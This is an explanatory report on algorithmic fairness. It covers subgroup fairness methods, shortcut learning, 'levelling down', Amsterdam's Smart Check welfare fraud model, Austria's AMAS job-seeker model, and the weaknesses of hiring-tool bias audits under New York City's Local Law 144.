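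Developers can't extend this approach to every possible group. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 1,024 groups, many of them nearly empty. And if "group" could mean any set of people, every imperfect tool would be unfair to the group of everyone it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect only groups defined by fairly simple rules based on protected attributes. For statistical parity, they multiply each group's share of the population by the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate, and require the result to stay below a limit.

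Multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population gives small groups less protection. A group that makes up 1% of the population and has a selection rate 50 percentage points below the overall rate scores 0.005. A group that makes up 25% and is only 5 points below scores 0.0125, so only the second group exceeds a limit of 0.01. Some allowance for group size is hard to avoid, because chance produces large gaps in small groups.

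An auditor can look for the worst-treated group by training a model to predict the tool's decisions from protected attributes alone. If "Black and female" predicts rejection well, the auditor has found a group to investigate. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as a standard problem in learning theory that no known method solves quickly in every case. In practice, ordinary learning methods often solve it.

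They also use the search in training. Like multicalibration, their method repeatedly finds and corrects the largest violation, but it misses groups that the data can't identify. On a dataset about crime in US communities, it produced models that had approximately equal false positive rates across a very large collection of groups defined from 18 protected attributes and still made useful predictions.

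### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Image classifiers have a similar problem with "shortcuts", features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in real use. A classifier may learn to recognize cows by the grass behind them and fail on a photo of a cow on a beach. Developers can break this link by editing the cows' backgrounds in the training photos.

Suppose that grass gives the right answer for 95% of the training photos, a photo agency's watermark for 90%, and the animal's shape for 85%, because some cows are partly hidden. A model that relied on the single best cue would use grass. Once the developer varied the backgrounds, the model would switch to the watermark instead of the animal's shape. Real models combine many cues, but training still rewards them for relying more on whichever shortcuts remain.

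Li and co-authors documented this effect in 2023 and named it after the arcade game Whac-a-Mole. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), it happens because real data contain several shortcuts and any set of edits deals with only some of them. The paper also notes that no method can identify shortcuts in general without extra information, because the same training data may fit two different accounts of which features will remain reliable.

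Testing can miss when a model replaces one shortcut with another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual evaluation checks whether a model avoids the known shortcuts, not whether it relies on meaningful features. The cow classifier would pass a test with new backgrounds as long as the watermarks remained. Similarly, if a developer removed zip codes from a hiring tool because they were a proxy for race, the tool could use the names of applicants' schools instead.

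### Who pays for equality?

Even when a correction considers the right groups, it can equalize them by helping the worse-off group or by harming the better-off one. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods rely too much on the second approach, which they call "levelling down".

Their main example is an imaginary tool for predicting lung cancer. Suppose it catches 80 of every 100 white patients who will develop the disease, but only 60 of every 100 Black patients. The developer can flag more borderline Black patients, so that the tool catches 70, but this also causes more false alarms. If flagging any more would cause too many, the developer can still close the gap by *not* flagging 10 of the white patients the tool used to catch, which lowers their number to 70 as well. This last step helps no Black patients and leaves 10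 white patients with undetected cancer.

Methods tend to do this because they equalize groups with the smallest loss of accuracy. Suppose the tool flags everyone whose risk is above 50%. If it stops flagging a white patient with a 55% risk, its chance of being right about that patient falls from 55% to 45%, whereas if it starts flagging a Black patient with a 20% risk, that chance falls from 80% to 20%. A method that optimizes only for accuracy and equality will make the first change, although a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan.

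A strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake, could see some good in this. By the same reasoning, abolishing public housing would improve things in one respect, because everyone would have equal access to it. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that greater equality might bring other benefits that outweigh a loss, but they say developers rarely measure these benefits or argue for them.

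Their own tests don't support the stronger claim that corrections help no one. When they ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, the disadvantaged group gained and the advantaged group lost. They object to any loss beyond what the other group's gain required. The stronger claim fits image recognition better. A study they cite by Zietlow and co-authors found that most methods in that field narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

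In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether the same happens with tabular data, the rows and columns that banks and courts typically use. They applied eight methods to each of 32 tasks with one protected attribute, 256 combinations in all. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% of them and fell in 3%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. The researchers call this pattern "zero-sum", meaning that one group gains what another loses.

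They suggest that the results differ from those in image recognition because the corrections carry over better to new cases. Large image models can fit their training data almost perfectly, so every group's training error is close to zero and a method has almost no gap to correct. On new images, the model may get worse for everyone. The tabular models still made errors on 9% of their training data, and the corrections affected each group in the same direction in training and in testing.

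These results are only loosely "zero-sum", because the gains and losses often differed in size. Fair-SMOTE and a method called adversarial debiasing both reduced the advantaged group's average selection rate from 48.9% to 46.2%. Fair-SMOTE raised the disadvantaged group's rate from 34.8% to 39.7%, while adversarial debiasing raised it only to 35.4%. A developer comparing the two on these rates would choose Fair-SMOTE, even though it had the worst record on the attribute that the correction did not consider.

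The advantaged group's loss was not always necessary, either. Chen and colleagues applied MirrorFair, one of the best methods, only to the disadvantaged group and left decisions about everyone else unchanged. The disadvantaged group's selection rate was at least as high as under the full correction in all 32 tasks, and the advantaged group's was significantly higher in 19. Accuracy was about the same. But the one-sided version scored worse on the usual fairness measures, with a significantly wider selection-rate gap in 16 tasks and a narrower one in only 1. A developer who picked the method with the smallest gap would have chosen the full correction, which lowered the advantaged group's selection rate more without giving the disadvantaged group any extra benefit.

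A drawback of the one-sided version is that it selects more people. It raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the full correction. A lender might be able to afford that, and a hospital might accept some extra scans. In such cases, Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace the demand for equality with a minimum standard for each group, such as catching at least 75% of cancers. The developer would then have to improve the tool for Black patients and would have no reason to make it worse for white ones. Checking this requires each group's rates on new data, but researchers often report only the gap between groups.

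When a firm has a fixed number of interviews, giving places to some applicants means taking them from others. The firm can still consider who loses places when it chooses a method, but comparing only two groups doesn't show this. When Chen and colleagues corrected for two attributes at once, the most advantaged of the four subgroups usually lost and the least advantaged usually gained, but the second most advantaged gained about as often as it lost. In the hiring example, where the developer considered only sex, three-quarters of the men who lost their places were non-white.

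## What happened when public agencies tried to build fair risk models?

Most of the corrections described so far were tested on benchmark datasets, where the results affected nobody's income. Amsterdam corrected a welfare fraud model called Smart Check, then used it on real welfare applicants and let outsiders examine the work. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, draws on the city's code and on tests that officials ran for the journalists because privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records. Few agencies have examined their own models this closely. Rotterdam told the newsroom that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

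### What Smart Check was for

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. A city policy adviser quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) said that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted its risk model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening and to select fewer people for investigation, more accurately.

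People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim of the city's risk model as keeping vulnerable people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. It also hoped to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the government used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents.

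Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. Any application that scored above 0.56 counted as "investigation-worthy", a category that includes honest mistakes as well as fraud.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the labels came from its own investigators. The city admitted that their judgments were partly subjective. The records also had a selective labels problem, since they covered only people whom someone had already decided to investigate. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

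### Four measures that disagree

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (statistical parity) | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

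Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The base rates can be calculated from the same figures. Wrongly flagged people made up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, so 53% of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate (13.70/25.86) and the base rate was 47%. The same calculation gives 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

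The city chose to equalize the false positive share because it reasoned that wrongful investigations do harm and that each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because a city only has to check the people it flags. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many of the people it didn't flag had done nothing wrong.

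But a model can do well on the chosen measure even if innocent people in a group with a high base rate are more likely to be flagged. Suppose the city had equalized the false positive share at 13.70% for both groups. Only 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so the wrong flags would have been spread over a smaller part of that group. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant.

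### How the city corrected the model

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Measured by false positive share, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

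The city responded by reweighting the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, a study of an Austrian model for job seekers, give the standard formula:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

As in the earlier example of past employees, this takes the share each combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated, and divides it by the combination's actual share. In an invented set of 100 cases, 60 are Western and 40 are non-Western, and 50 of the 100 are investigation-worthy.

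| | Cases | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 25 | 30 | 1.20 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 35 | 30 | 0.86 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 25 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 15 | 20 | 1.33 |

For the first row, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.20. After weighting, half of each group counts as investigation-worthy, up from 42% of the Western cases and down from 63% of the non-Western ones. The city adjusted its weights in the same directions.

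The formula does not include false positives. Equal label rates in the training data push a model toward flagging both groups equally often, which is statistical parity, but the city wanted equal false positive shares. It could only check for this by retraining the model and counting the false positives again. After retraining, the shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

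The reweighting did less for other groups. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and this gap widened. The city didn't notice because, as a spokesperson later confirmed, it had never compared parents with anyone else. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials that a model corrected for migration background overall could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes.

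### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model over several months, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was right about as often.

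The city's own account is more favorable. According to its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts can't both be right about the same comparison, because if the model sent more people to investigators and was right equally often, it must also have produced more false positives.

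Neither account has a good baseline for comparison. The newsroom says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but according to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications. If the newsroom is right, nobody knows which of those 1,600 applicants the caseworkers would have flagged, so any comparison has to use earlier applicants. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own results when it reran parts of the analysis for the journalists. The journalists considered the differences too large to be rounding errors but too small to change the findings.

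### Why did the bias come back?

The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality. A fixed correction suits the applicants on whom the developer tested it. If it removes a gap of 4 percentage points, but the next year's applicants would have had a gap of only 1 point, it creates a gap of 3 points in the other direction.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between men and women also reversed. The city didn't adjust its weights for sex, and the reweighted model still flagged too many men when the city tested it on the older applications. Something else must have changed between that test and the pilot, or the difference was partly luck.

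The applicants may have changed. Other public systems have shown large shifts over time. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports that at Barcelona's public employment agency, the gap between men's and women's chances of reaching an employer's shortlist narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Running Amsterdam's *uncorrected* model on the pilot applicants would help test this explanation. If it also wrongly flagged more Dutch people and women, the reweighting did not cause the reversal.

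A badly set threshold explains the extra investigations better than it explains the bias. About half the cases in the model's training data warranted investigation. If only 7% of ordinary applicants do, and applicants who warrant investigation and those who don't otherwise look the same as in the training data, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a risk of only about 9%. The threshold was therefore probably far too low. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold, but doesn't think it explains the change in which groups the model wrongly flagged.

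Small numbers may account for some of that change. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, which is 22% more. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. If the model wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, also a 22% difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 25 times. Anyone with the actual counts for each group can run this test, so the pilot data can settle this explanation better than the others. Even a convincing result would show only that the gap was real and wouldn't identify its cause.

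The labels are harder to check. A flag counted as wrong if the investigator found nothing, so if investigators judged one group more strictly than another, the model would look biased. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 60 in each group have real problems. If investigators also treat 10 harmless irregularities in non-Dutch files as problems, the records will show 40 wrong flags for Dutch applicants and 30 for non-Dutch ones. The city couldn't detect this from the counts, because they depend on the investigators' judgments. It would need a second team to judge the same files without knowing the applicants' nationality or sex.

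### Back to the caseworkers

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's managers had wanted about another year to refine the model, but they couldn't rule out that it discriminated. The city council later agreed to end the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

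The decision returned the work to caseworkers, and the city already knew that they were biased too. When it tested the first version of the model, it had run the same test on the caseworkers' screening, which agencies rarely do. That version was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants, whereas caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In the pilot, the corrected model was also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, but the model and the caseworkers were not compared side by side, so it is unclear whose errors were worse.

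Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that going back to caseworkers was also a choice, and that it avoided the question of their bias. The city required certainty that the model did not unintentionally discriminate, a standard nobody had applied to the caseworkers. No screening process could meet it, because a test on a finite number of applicants can never prove that a gap between groups is exactly zero.

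Human bias is also hard to measure once the model is gone. Weeks before the pilot ended, Amsterdam's executive agreed in a reply to the local audit office that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions as in an algorithm (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). Complaints provide little evidence. A letter to the council reports 301 complaints over three years about how the welfare department treated people (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*). Staff don't sort these by type, and since 2020 they had used the word "discrimination" in describing only four.

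According to the letter, the city planned to check people at random as well as on suspicion, to see whether bias plays a role. This is a better test because random checks show how often people whom nobody suspects have made mistakes. The 3,400 training cases lacked that information, so random checks would have been useful before anyone built a model.

### Objections to the goal itself

Some critics opposed even a fairer version of Smart Check. The Participation Council, an advisory group of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, heard about the plan in late 2021 and in March 2022 called on the city to stop it. The council considered age a discriminatory risk factor and complained that the city was using people's data without democratic control. It also thought processing every applicant's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age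 and some other variables, then continued with the project.

Removing variables addressed the first complaint but not the other two. Even if Smart Check had equalized every fairness measure, the city would still have been scoring everyone to find a few. The critics didn't prefer the caseworkers either. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the burden of paperwork and officials' distrust of applicants.

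De Zwart gave the city two reasons to stop. He considered the risk of automating unequal treatment unavoidable, and he saw too little evidence that the model was needed. He also questioned whether a government may use past cases to judge what people will do. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Its errors would do much less damage, since a false positive would mean an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

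Amnesty International (2023) called on the Dutch government to require a binding human rights test for public-sector algorithms and to ban nationality and ethnicity as criteria in risk profiles. The ban alone would probably not have stopped Smart Check, which didn't use nationality to score anyone. The city used nationality only to weight the training cases and to measure bias, and would have struggled to find that bias without it.

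Officials thought these objections gave too little weight to how the model might help applicants. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have accepted it, because members feared another scandal. But the two sides were partly answering different questions. A lower rate of wrongful investigations is a reason to prefer one screening method to another, but the council was disputing whether the city should screen people this way at all.

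### Austria's model for job seekers

In 2018, Austria's public employment service began piloting AMAS, a system that estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work to predict who needed help. People with a chance above 66% would get little support because they were expected to find work on their own. Those with a long-term chance below 25% would go to outside providers, and everyone else would have priority for training and other programs.

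Critics noticed that the main published model gave lower scores to women and to people from outside the EU. It also counted caring responsibilities against women but not against men. In 2020 the data protection authority banned the system for lack of a legal basis. The employment service appealed and won, and the authority then challenged that ruling.

Achterhold and colleagues rebuilt the version for young adults from its published coefficients and applied it to 678 Viennese job seekers under 25 who had registered in 2014. They held back 30% of the group, about 200 people, for testing, and the model predicted correctly for 67% of those. This is no better than predicting that nobody would find work, since only about a third did.

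In this version, being a woman raised the score, and a high score meant less support. The published results imply that the model predicted about 21% of the young women would find work, compared with 2% of the young men. The young women did find work more often, but the actual gap was 9 percentage points, not 19. Among job seekers who stayed out of work and needed help, the model wrongly gave women a high score much more often than men.

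The researchers also trained a new model on the Viennese data and tried several corrections. The table shows gaps as women's rates minus men's, in percentage points. A "positive" prediction is a prediction that someone will find work.

| Model | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS | 19 | 19 | 19 | 67% |
| AMAS, decisions adjusted by group | 2 | −2 | 4 | 64% |
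| New model | 30 | 40 | 23 | 69% |
| New model, reweighted | 10 | 10 | 9 | 66% |
| New model, decisions adjusted by group | 3 | −1 | 3 | 65% |

The corrections narrowed the gaps considerably, and Achterhold and colleagues conclude that they reduced bias without doing too much harm to the predictions. But accuracy is a poor measure of that harm, because a rule that ignores everyone's record is right 67% of the time. After the adjustment by group, only 38% of the people whom AMAS expected to find work did so, down from 50%. Picking people at random would have been right about 33% of the time.

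The adjustment also raised the overall false positive rate, which here means the share of people needing help whom the model would pass over, from 7% to 11%. The rate fell from roughly 19% to 13% for women but rose from almost zero to about 9% for men. Reweighting the new model looks like a better tradeoff, since its positive predictions were right 48% of the time and its false positive rate fell from 13% to 11%.

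These figures rest on very few people. AMAS made a positive prediction for only about 20 of the 200 people in the test, and about half of those predictions were wrong. The outcomes also reflect help from caseworkers, so they don't show who would have found work without it. And the researchers tested the corrections on people from the same survey that supplied the training data. Smart Check passed a harder test, on a later set of applications, but then failed in its pilot.

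### Must fixing one measure make another worse?

When Amsterdam reweighted Smart Check, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports says that when base rates differ, reducing bias in the false positive rate is mathematically guaranteed to increase it in the false discovery rate, in statistical parity or in both. But the impossibility theorem rules out only exact equality on all the measures, so narrowing one gap need not widen another.

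The city's own figures provide a counterexample, in which three gaps narrow and none widens. If the city had cancelled a randomly chosen quarter of the flags that the first version of the model put on non-Dutch applicants, the share of them flagged would have fallen, on average, from 53% to 40%, narrowing the gap with Dutch applicants from 18 points to 5. The gap in false positive rates would have fallen from 18 points to 7, and the gap in false positive shares from 4 points to less than half a point. The false discovery rate would have stayed at 33%, because random cancellation removes right and wrong flags in equal proportion.

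This would be a bad policy because it would discard good leads along with bad ones and openly treat people differently by nationality. A sensible city would cancel the least certain flags first, which does create the trade-off. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than flags on Dutch applicants, and removing the least certain ones would make the rest more reliable still, widening the gap in false discovery rates. Reweighting probably had a similar effect, because it made the model less likely to flag people with a non-Western nationality.

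Better prediction would have avoided this waste. If the first version had correctly flagged 27 of every 100 Dutch applicants instead of about 21, without making more mistakes, the false discovery rates would have been equal and the gap in false positive rates would not have widened.

The Austrian results also contradict the strong version of the claim. Reweighting the new model narrowed the gap in positive predictions from 30 points to 10 and the gap in false positive rates from 23 to 9, although women and men found work at different rates. Achterhold and colleagues didn't compare false discovery rates, so their study doesn't show whether that gap widened, as it did in Amsterdam.

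## How can a system pass a bias audit and still discriminate?

Amsterdam kept testing Smart Check until the results gave it a reason to drop it. An employer that buys hiring software usually has much less evidence. It may have only a bias audit that used other employers' applicants, perhaps a year ago. Every figure in that audit can be correct even if the software discriminates against this employer's current applicants.

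### The four-fifths rule

US hiring audits usually report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring process disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it to. But the four-fifths rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

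The rule can flag chance differences in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones, as can the fixed limits that Ferrara criticizes, so investigators also check whether a gap is statistically significant.

### Two jobs that cancel out

The result also depends on which applicants the auditor counts together. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs, and each job attracts 100 people from each of two groups.

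| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 (group B) |
| Warehouse worker | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 (group A) |
| Both jobs together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

The results for each job fail the four-fifths rule badly, but the pooled results show equal selection rates for both groups. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

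Pooling can even hide a disparity that runs the same way in every job. Suppose the tool advances 80% of group A and 60% of group B for a job that is easy to get, and 40% and 30% for a competitive one. The impact ratio for B is 0.75 for both jobs. If 300 of B's 400 applicants apply for the easy job and 300 of A's 400 apply for the competitive one, the tool advances 210 people from B and 200 from A, so it appears slightly biased against A in the pooled figures.

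### What pooling hid at pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues obtained data from pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who played like the employees. Pymetrics also tried to remove bias from every model.

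The data cover almost 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, as pymetrics had done in an earlier analysis, and also found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

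They then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.62% showed adverse impact against them (17.6% without the correction). Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications, almost 40,000, to those positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of those applications would have succeeded. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions showed adverse impact, and Asian applicants sent 14.74% of their applications to those positions.

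Little of this comes from opposite disparities canceling out, because only about 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Most of the disparities disappeared when they were averaged with the many positions that had none.

Outside researchers had previously inspected seven pymetrics models, in a study that the company funded, and found that pymetrics had constrained the models during training to avoid adverse impact. Both findings can be true, since the seven may not have been typical of the 555 models in the dataset. Also, a model that treats groups equally among employees and random people may not do so among applicants for a particular job, just as the stop-and-frisk model's equal error rates did not hold for the whole city.

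Only about 40% of applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted adverse impact, since many affected people and positions dropped out of the analysis. This seems right for the number of people, but the percentages could be off in either direction if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't. The researchers also couldn't test whether the games predicted job performance, or whether another tool would have served employers as well with smaller disparities. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't by itself make a tool illegal.

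It is also unclear whether employers would have done better without pymetrics. Kline and co-authors sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That figure doesn't measure the same thing as the 10.62% for pymetrics, because the study used applications that were comparable except for the details it changed, while the pymetrics figures compare real applicants who may differ in many ways.

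Even a separate audit of every position would miss the harm of the same people being rejected repeatedly. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation for any of them, more than expected if the models had decided independently. In the data from Kline and co-authors, where many different employers did the screening, repeated rejections were about as common as expected by chance. An employer that audits only its own hiring can't see that the people it rejects are also being rejected everywhere else.

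### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools and to publish a summary of the results. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it only gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median.

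The median may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 500 from each group score above the median, so the reported impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them come from one group, the other group's actual impact ratio is 0.33.

The law covers sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age, disability or pregnancy. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026).

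An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several employers and jobs, even if little or none of the data is its own. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data, the method that hid the disparities at pymetrics. Gerchick and colleagues, who collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, suspect that JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies published results from the same underlying analyses. If there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data. In one case, the test data was computer-generated random numbers, which can't show how the tool treats people.

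Missing data make the published ratios even less certain. Suppose a tool advances 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to group B, and the most selected group also has a rate of 50%. Another 50 applicants didn't state their group. If they all belonged to B, its true selection rate could be between 33% (50 of 150) and 67% (100 of 150), so its impact ratio could be as low as 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that reported how many people had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% could be.

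Most employers have published no bias audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Wright and colleagues (2024) found in *Null Compliance* that employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law covers their software that a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. An employer with bad results has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published results may be better than those of the tools in use overall.

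In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The audit called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints badly, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city also had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

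The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts bias audits. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but they will have the same weaknesses unless the city also changes what the audits measure.

### When the model changes after the audit

Under Local Law 144, an employer can rely on an audit for up to a year. This assumes that the tool stays much the same, which an employer can't guarantee if it rents a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Google.

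Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested this by running the same audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers. The models had to decide whether to fund a startup and how much to invest. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

Of the four models from the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same identifier a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts. In 2025, founders from elite universities received 0.47 standard deviations more money than other founders. In 2026, the difference was 0.37. The 0.30 advantage that French names had over white American names in 2025 had disappeared.

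Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). But the experiment used only 36 founder names, and no single change was significant after Facchini allowed for differences between names and for testing nine effects. A third test, five weeks after the second, gave similar results for GPT-4.1, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation for the larger changes. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced it under the same name.

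The direction of the main bias was much more stable than its size. All 16 runs, including those on newer models, favored founders from elite universities. But the bias can move to a different part of the decision. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got funding, the elite group's advantage in funding amount fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would think the bias had shrunk.

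These results don't show that the models became more discriminatory, because an elite education isn't a protected attribute and a preference for it may be defensible. But they suggest that a one-year limit is arbitrary, since a provider can change a model the day after an audit. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, and would require providers to announce changes and identify the exact version behind each response.

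### Choosing the result that passes

A developer who wants to pass an audit can also choose the most favorable of several legitimate calculations. Gerchick and colleagues discuss this as "discrimination-hacking", a term modeled on p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

Suppose a tool advances 40% of one group and 30% of another, so the true impact ratio is 0.75. More than a third of random samples of 100 applicants from each group will have a measured ratio of at least 0.8. A developer who tests five separate samples has about a 90% chance that at least one will pass, and can publish only that result.

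The result also depends on which groups the auditor compares. If a tool advances 60% of group A, 50% of group B and 42% of group C, C's impact ratio is 0.70. If the auditor leaves A out because it is small, C is compared with B instead and its ratio rises to 0.84. In 54% of the New York audits, at least one group had a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mainly to different interpretations of which groups to include, so an auditor can choose a comparison that makes the tool look fairer without intending to mislead anyone.

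The simplest safeguard is to make developers commit to the metric, the groups and the data before they see any results. Facchini wrote an analysis plan before the last round of tests and disclosed where the analysis later departed from it, so readers can judge the departures.

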